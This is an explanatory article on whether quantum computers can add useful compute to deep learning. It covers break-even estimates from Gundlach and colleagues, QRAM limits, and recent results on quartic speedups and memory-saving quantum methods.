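A dollar buys far fewer operations on a quantum computer than on a GPU. Quantum hardware could therefore add to compute for AI only indirectly, by running algorithms that need so few operations that they finish before a GPU would. In *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (November 2025), Hans Gundlach, Hrvoje Kukina, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson extrapolated hardware trends to estimate when this might happen in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They concluded that, without a breakthrough, quantum computers won't have a meaningful effect on deep learning in the next decade or two.

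### Three limits on problem size

Their model builds on the work of Choi, Moses and Thompson (2023), in *The Quantum Tortoise and the Classical Hare*. A quantum computer has a "quantum economic advantage" on a problem if it can solve the problem faster than an ordinary computer that costs as much. Suppose that a problem of size n takes C(n) steps on the ordinary computer and Q(n) steps on the quantum one, and that the ordinary computer does S operations for each quantum operation. The quantum computer wins if

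C(n) > S × Q(n).

If a quantum algorithm scales better than the classical one, it is faster above some problem size. The problem must also be small enough for the available logical qubits. Gundlach and colleagues added a time limit of one month, because developers can't wait years for one part of a training run.

Searching an unsorted list of N entries takes N steps on a classical computer and √N steps on a quantum computer. If each quantum step takes S times as long as a classical step, the two computers take equal time when N = S√N, or N = S². With a slowdown S of 10¹³, they break even at a list of 10²⁶ entries.

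### Where the factor of 10¹³ comes from

Gundlach and colleagues multiply three rough factors. Superconducting gates are about 10³ times slower than operations on an ordinary chip, error correction contributes another factor of 10², and a dollar buys about 10⁸ times more parallel work on GPUs.

They also compare quantum chips with GPUs by operations per dollar. IBM charged $1.60 per second for a 27-qubit chip running at about 2 million gates per second. Dividing by 100 for error correction leaves about 20,000 logical operations per second, or roughly 10⁵ per dollar if all the qubits work in parallel. An H100 GPU rents for $2 to $4 an hour, so a dollar buys about 1,200 seconds. At its highest advertised speed, it performs about 10¹⁸ operations in that time, 10¹³ times as many as the quantum chip performs for a dollar.

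This comparison is generous to quantum hardware. A logical qubit good enough for a long computation needs hundreds or thousands of physical qubits, so a 27-qubit chip couldn't hold even one. On the other hand, cloud prices for early machines are weak evidence of what a mass-produced machine would cost.

Choi and colleagues had used a slowdown of only 10⁶, which puts the break-even point for search at 10¹² entries. That search would need about 40 logical qubits, and they expected IBM to have enough hardware for it in 2026 or 2027. The larger slowdown is higher mostly because it compares the quantum computer with GPUs instead of an ordinary processor and includes error correction in the price comparison. It is more appropriate for deep learning, whose calculations split easily across many GPUs, while the smaller figure is closer for tasks that have to run one step at a time.

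### Search, multiplication and attention

The table applies the 10¹³ slowdown to four tasks, ignoring constant factors in the algorithms.

| Task | Steps, ordinary | Steps, quantum | Break-even size | Size in AI today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | N | √N | 10²⁶ candidates | Several hundred trials |
| Multiplying two N × N matrices | N³ | N² | 10¹³ rows | About 16,000 rows |
| Attention over N tokens | N² | N^1.5 | At least 10²⁶ tokens | Whole training datasets: 10¹³ tokens |
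| Clustering N items | N | log N | 5 × 10¹⁴ items | 10¹³ tokens |

The search row covers hyperparameter search, in which developers train a network with many different settings to find the best ones. The largest such search Gundlach and colleagues know of ran several hundred experiments, but they find that a quantum advantage would require 10²⁴. Their figure is lower than 10²⁶, probably because of the time limit. A search of 10²⁶ entries takes 10¹³ quantum steps, or 16 years at 20,000 steps per second. Finishing a break-even search within a month would require a machine about 14 times faster, which would lower the break-even point to about 5 × 10²³.

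Even this understates the difficulty, because each step of a hyperparameter search requires training a network. The quantum method also fails if the same settings give different results on different runs, as they usually do in practice when training involves randomness. And it has to beat non-quantum methods that don't try settings blindly. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, could use quantum search to choose its next action, but only if it had more than 10²⁰ options.

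The prospects are worse for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the work in a neural network. At break-even, the quantum computer would need 10²⁶ steps, or more than 100 trillion years. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each token (a word or part of a word) to the others, has a similar problem. Another proposal speeds up training and inference in networks with many connections per neuron. The speedup is at most the number of connections per neuron, about 16,000 in a large language model, which is far too small to offset a 10¹³-fold slowdown.

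### Exponential speedups and quantum memory

Quantum computers look much more promising for clustering, which sorts data into groups of similar items. Developers use clustering to remove duplicates and choose training data, and the quantum version's running time barely grows with the size of the dataset. Given how much slower quantum hardware currently is than classical hardware, the quantum version would match the classical one's speed on datasets about 50 times the size of today's largest text datasets, which were more than doubling every year. But it works only if the data fall into well-separated groups and the computer has quantum random access memory (QRAM).

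Ordinary memory returns one item per request, whereas QRAM would return many items in superposition, so an algorithm could work on all of them at once. A machine that had to read N items one by one would need N steps before it could start computing, which would eliminate the exponential speedup.

The best-known QRAM design sends each request through a tree of switches. Only a few switches are active at a time, but the tree needs about N switches for N items, and correcting errors in all of them would take work proportional to N. Search can't skip this correction, because searching 10²⁴ items would require an error rate below one in a trillion per switch. Many linear-algebra algorithms make fewer requests and can tolerate more errors. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that QRAM may restrict some algorithms to about a trillion (2⁴⁰) items. That is too small for clustering to break even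 unless the slowdown falls about 360-fold.

Many proposals for faster training depend on the HHL algorithm, named after Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, which solves a system of n linear equations in a time that grows with log n. The exponential speedup requires that:

- the computer can load the right-hand side of the equations quickly;
- each equation involves only a few of the unknowns;
- small errors in the input don't become large errors in the solution;
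- the user needs only a summary of the solution, since reading all n values takes at least n steps;
- the equations can't be compressed into a much smaller system, which ordinary algorithms could also solve quickly.

One quantum proposal for very wide neural networks works only on data that meets certain conditions. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, meets them, but nobody knows whether other datasets would. The method also returns a trained network's answers but not its weights, so developers couldn't copy the network onto ordinary chips.

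*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The proof establishes that a quantum computer can save exponentially many reads of its input only if the problem has some special structure, which supports the view that conditions on quantum speedups are unavoidable. It does not show how many problems in AI have that structure.

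### Which inputs change the answer

Faster growth in qubit counts makes little difference to these forecasts, which depend more on speed and price. A search of 10²⁶ entries needs only about 87 logical qubits, not counting any QRAM, so running time limits the search long before the number of qubits does.

| Change | Slowdown | Break-even search | Time for that search | Break-even matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
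| None | 10¹³ | 10²⁶ entries | 16 years | 10¹³ rows |
| Error correction costs nothing | 10¹¹ | 10²² entries | 14 hours | 10¹¹ rows |
| Machine time 1,000 times cheaper | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ entries | 6 days | 10¹⁰ rows |
| Gates 1,000 times faster, same price | 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ entries | 8 minutes | 10¹⁰ rows |

Any of these improvements would bring a break-even search within the time limit, but it still wouldn't be a search that developers actually run. Better gates help only gradually. Under the researchers' scaling rule, halving the gate error rate from 0.1 to 0.05 percent reduces the resources needed for logical operations by a factor of about 2.3.

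For quantum computers to break even on matrices with 16,000 rows, the slowdown would have to halve 29 times. If quantum operations per dollar doubled every year and GPUs stopped improving, that would take 29 years. If GPU price-performance kept doubling every 1.7 years, it would take about 70 years. A plateau in silicon would therefore bring the break-even date much closer, unless another kind of conventional chip replaced it.

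Other types of qubit don't obviously help. Gundlach and colleagues found that trapped-ion gates were about 1,000 times slower and about 1,000 times more expensive than superconducting ones. Neutral atoms looked more competitive, at about 10 cents per second and 400 nanoseconds per gate, but their slow error checks make gate time a poor guide to their speed. Photonic quantum computers might be faster, but there is too little data to say.

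Three of the four researchers also worked on a public calculator that lets users change these assumptions. Using companies' own roadmaps, Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* that IBM and IonQ would first reach an advantage in search in 2030, and QuEra, which makes neutral-atom machines, in 2025. They considered the roadmaps too optimistic, especially QuEra's, and no such advantage appeared in 2025. They also found that dates for breaking RSA-2048 depend mostly on qubit counts, while dates for search depend heavily on speed. An accurate forecast of when quantum computers will break encryption can therefore be of little use in predicting when they will help with AI.

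### What a better algorithm could do

A larger algorithmic gain would help more than any of these hardware changes. Suppose the quantum algorithm takes M steps and the ordinary one takes M^d. They break even when

M = S^(1/(d−1)).

With a slowdown of 10¹³, a quadratic speedup (d = 2) needs 10¹³ quantum steps to break even, and a cubic speedup needs about 3 million. A quartic speedup needs about 22,000, which takes roughly a second.

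Babbush, McClean and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using prices in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020). They estimated that an error-corrected Toffoli gate would take 170 microseconds and compared a simple quantum subroutine of 100 such gates with the same calculation on 3,000 ordinary processors. With a quadratic speedup, the quantum computer would have to run for about a year to match the ordinary processors. By their formula, a quartic speedup would reduce this to about 20 seconds.

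Quantum computers have a quartic speedup in linear algebra. Researchers had hoped for an exponential one, but ordinary algorithms with comparable access to the data removed that advantage, in what is called dequantization. The best of these algorithms still needed about the fourth power of the number of memory requests that a quantum computer makes. *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* (Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proved that no ordinary algorithm of this kind can do much better in the worst case. The AI model GPT-6.1 Sol found the paper's main result.

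The speedup is hard to use because it assumes QRAM. For the hardest matrices with n rows, the quantum computer makes about √n requests and the ordinary computer about n². If each request takes one operation, the quantum computer matches the ordinary one at about 460 million rows. Such a matrix has 2 × 10¹⁷ entries, about 200,000 times more than the suggested QRAM limit. The proof also leaves out filling the memory, which takes about n² steps, as many as the ordinary algorithm needs. The speedup would therefore help only if the computer used the same matrix many times.

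### Saving memory instead of time

The strongest result in favour of quantum machine learning in 2026 avoids QRAM. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reads data items one at a time, uses each to rotate the quantum state slightly and then discards it. The rotations build up until the computer can answer questions about the whole dataset. The paper proves that an ordinary computer would need exponentially more memory to do certain classification and data-compression tasks in general. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard.

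In simulations with film reviews and genetic data from single cells, fewer than 60 logical qubits replaced 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. Sixty million numbers fit easily into a laptop's memory, so the practical benefit would come only with much larger datasets. The researchers expect a few hundred logical qubits to outperform even extremely large ordinary systems if the trend in their simulations continues.

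This method saves memory but not time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer with enough memory might be faster. At 20,000 steps per second, reading 10¹³ tokens would take about 16 years, even with only one step per token. Running many of the rotations in parallel might shorten this considerably, but the researchers haven't yet worked out how to do it. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) suggests that loading time may remain a barrier. McClean also worked on the method.

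Experiments on real hardware are still small. *Scalable On-Hardware Training of Quantum Neural Networks* reports a 2026 experiment that trained a 16-qubit network on a trapped-ion machine and scored about 1 percent better than an ordinary model. An ordinary computer can easily simulate 16 qubits, since their state is described by only 65,536 complex numbers. *Quantum Computing Rescues an AI at Its Memory Limit* (Parker, 2026) describes how Multiverse Computing improved a language model with 8 billion parameters by adding about 6,000 quantum ones. To show a quantum advantage, the quantum parameters would have to improve the model more than the same number of added ordinary parameters would.

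Quantum computers have a clearer advantage when the data come from quantum systems. PostQuantum's *Quantum AI* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used entangled light to learn the properties of a physical process from almost a trillion times fewer samples than a conventional method without entanglement would need. Tomašev and colleagues suspect that quantum computers will first help AI by producing training data about molecules and materials that are hard to simulate or measure. Ordinary chips would still do the training, so AI would gain better data rather than more compute.
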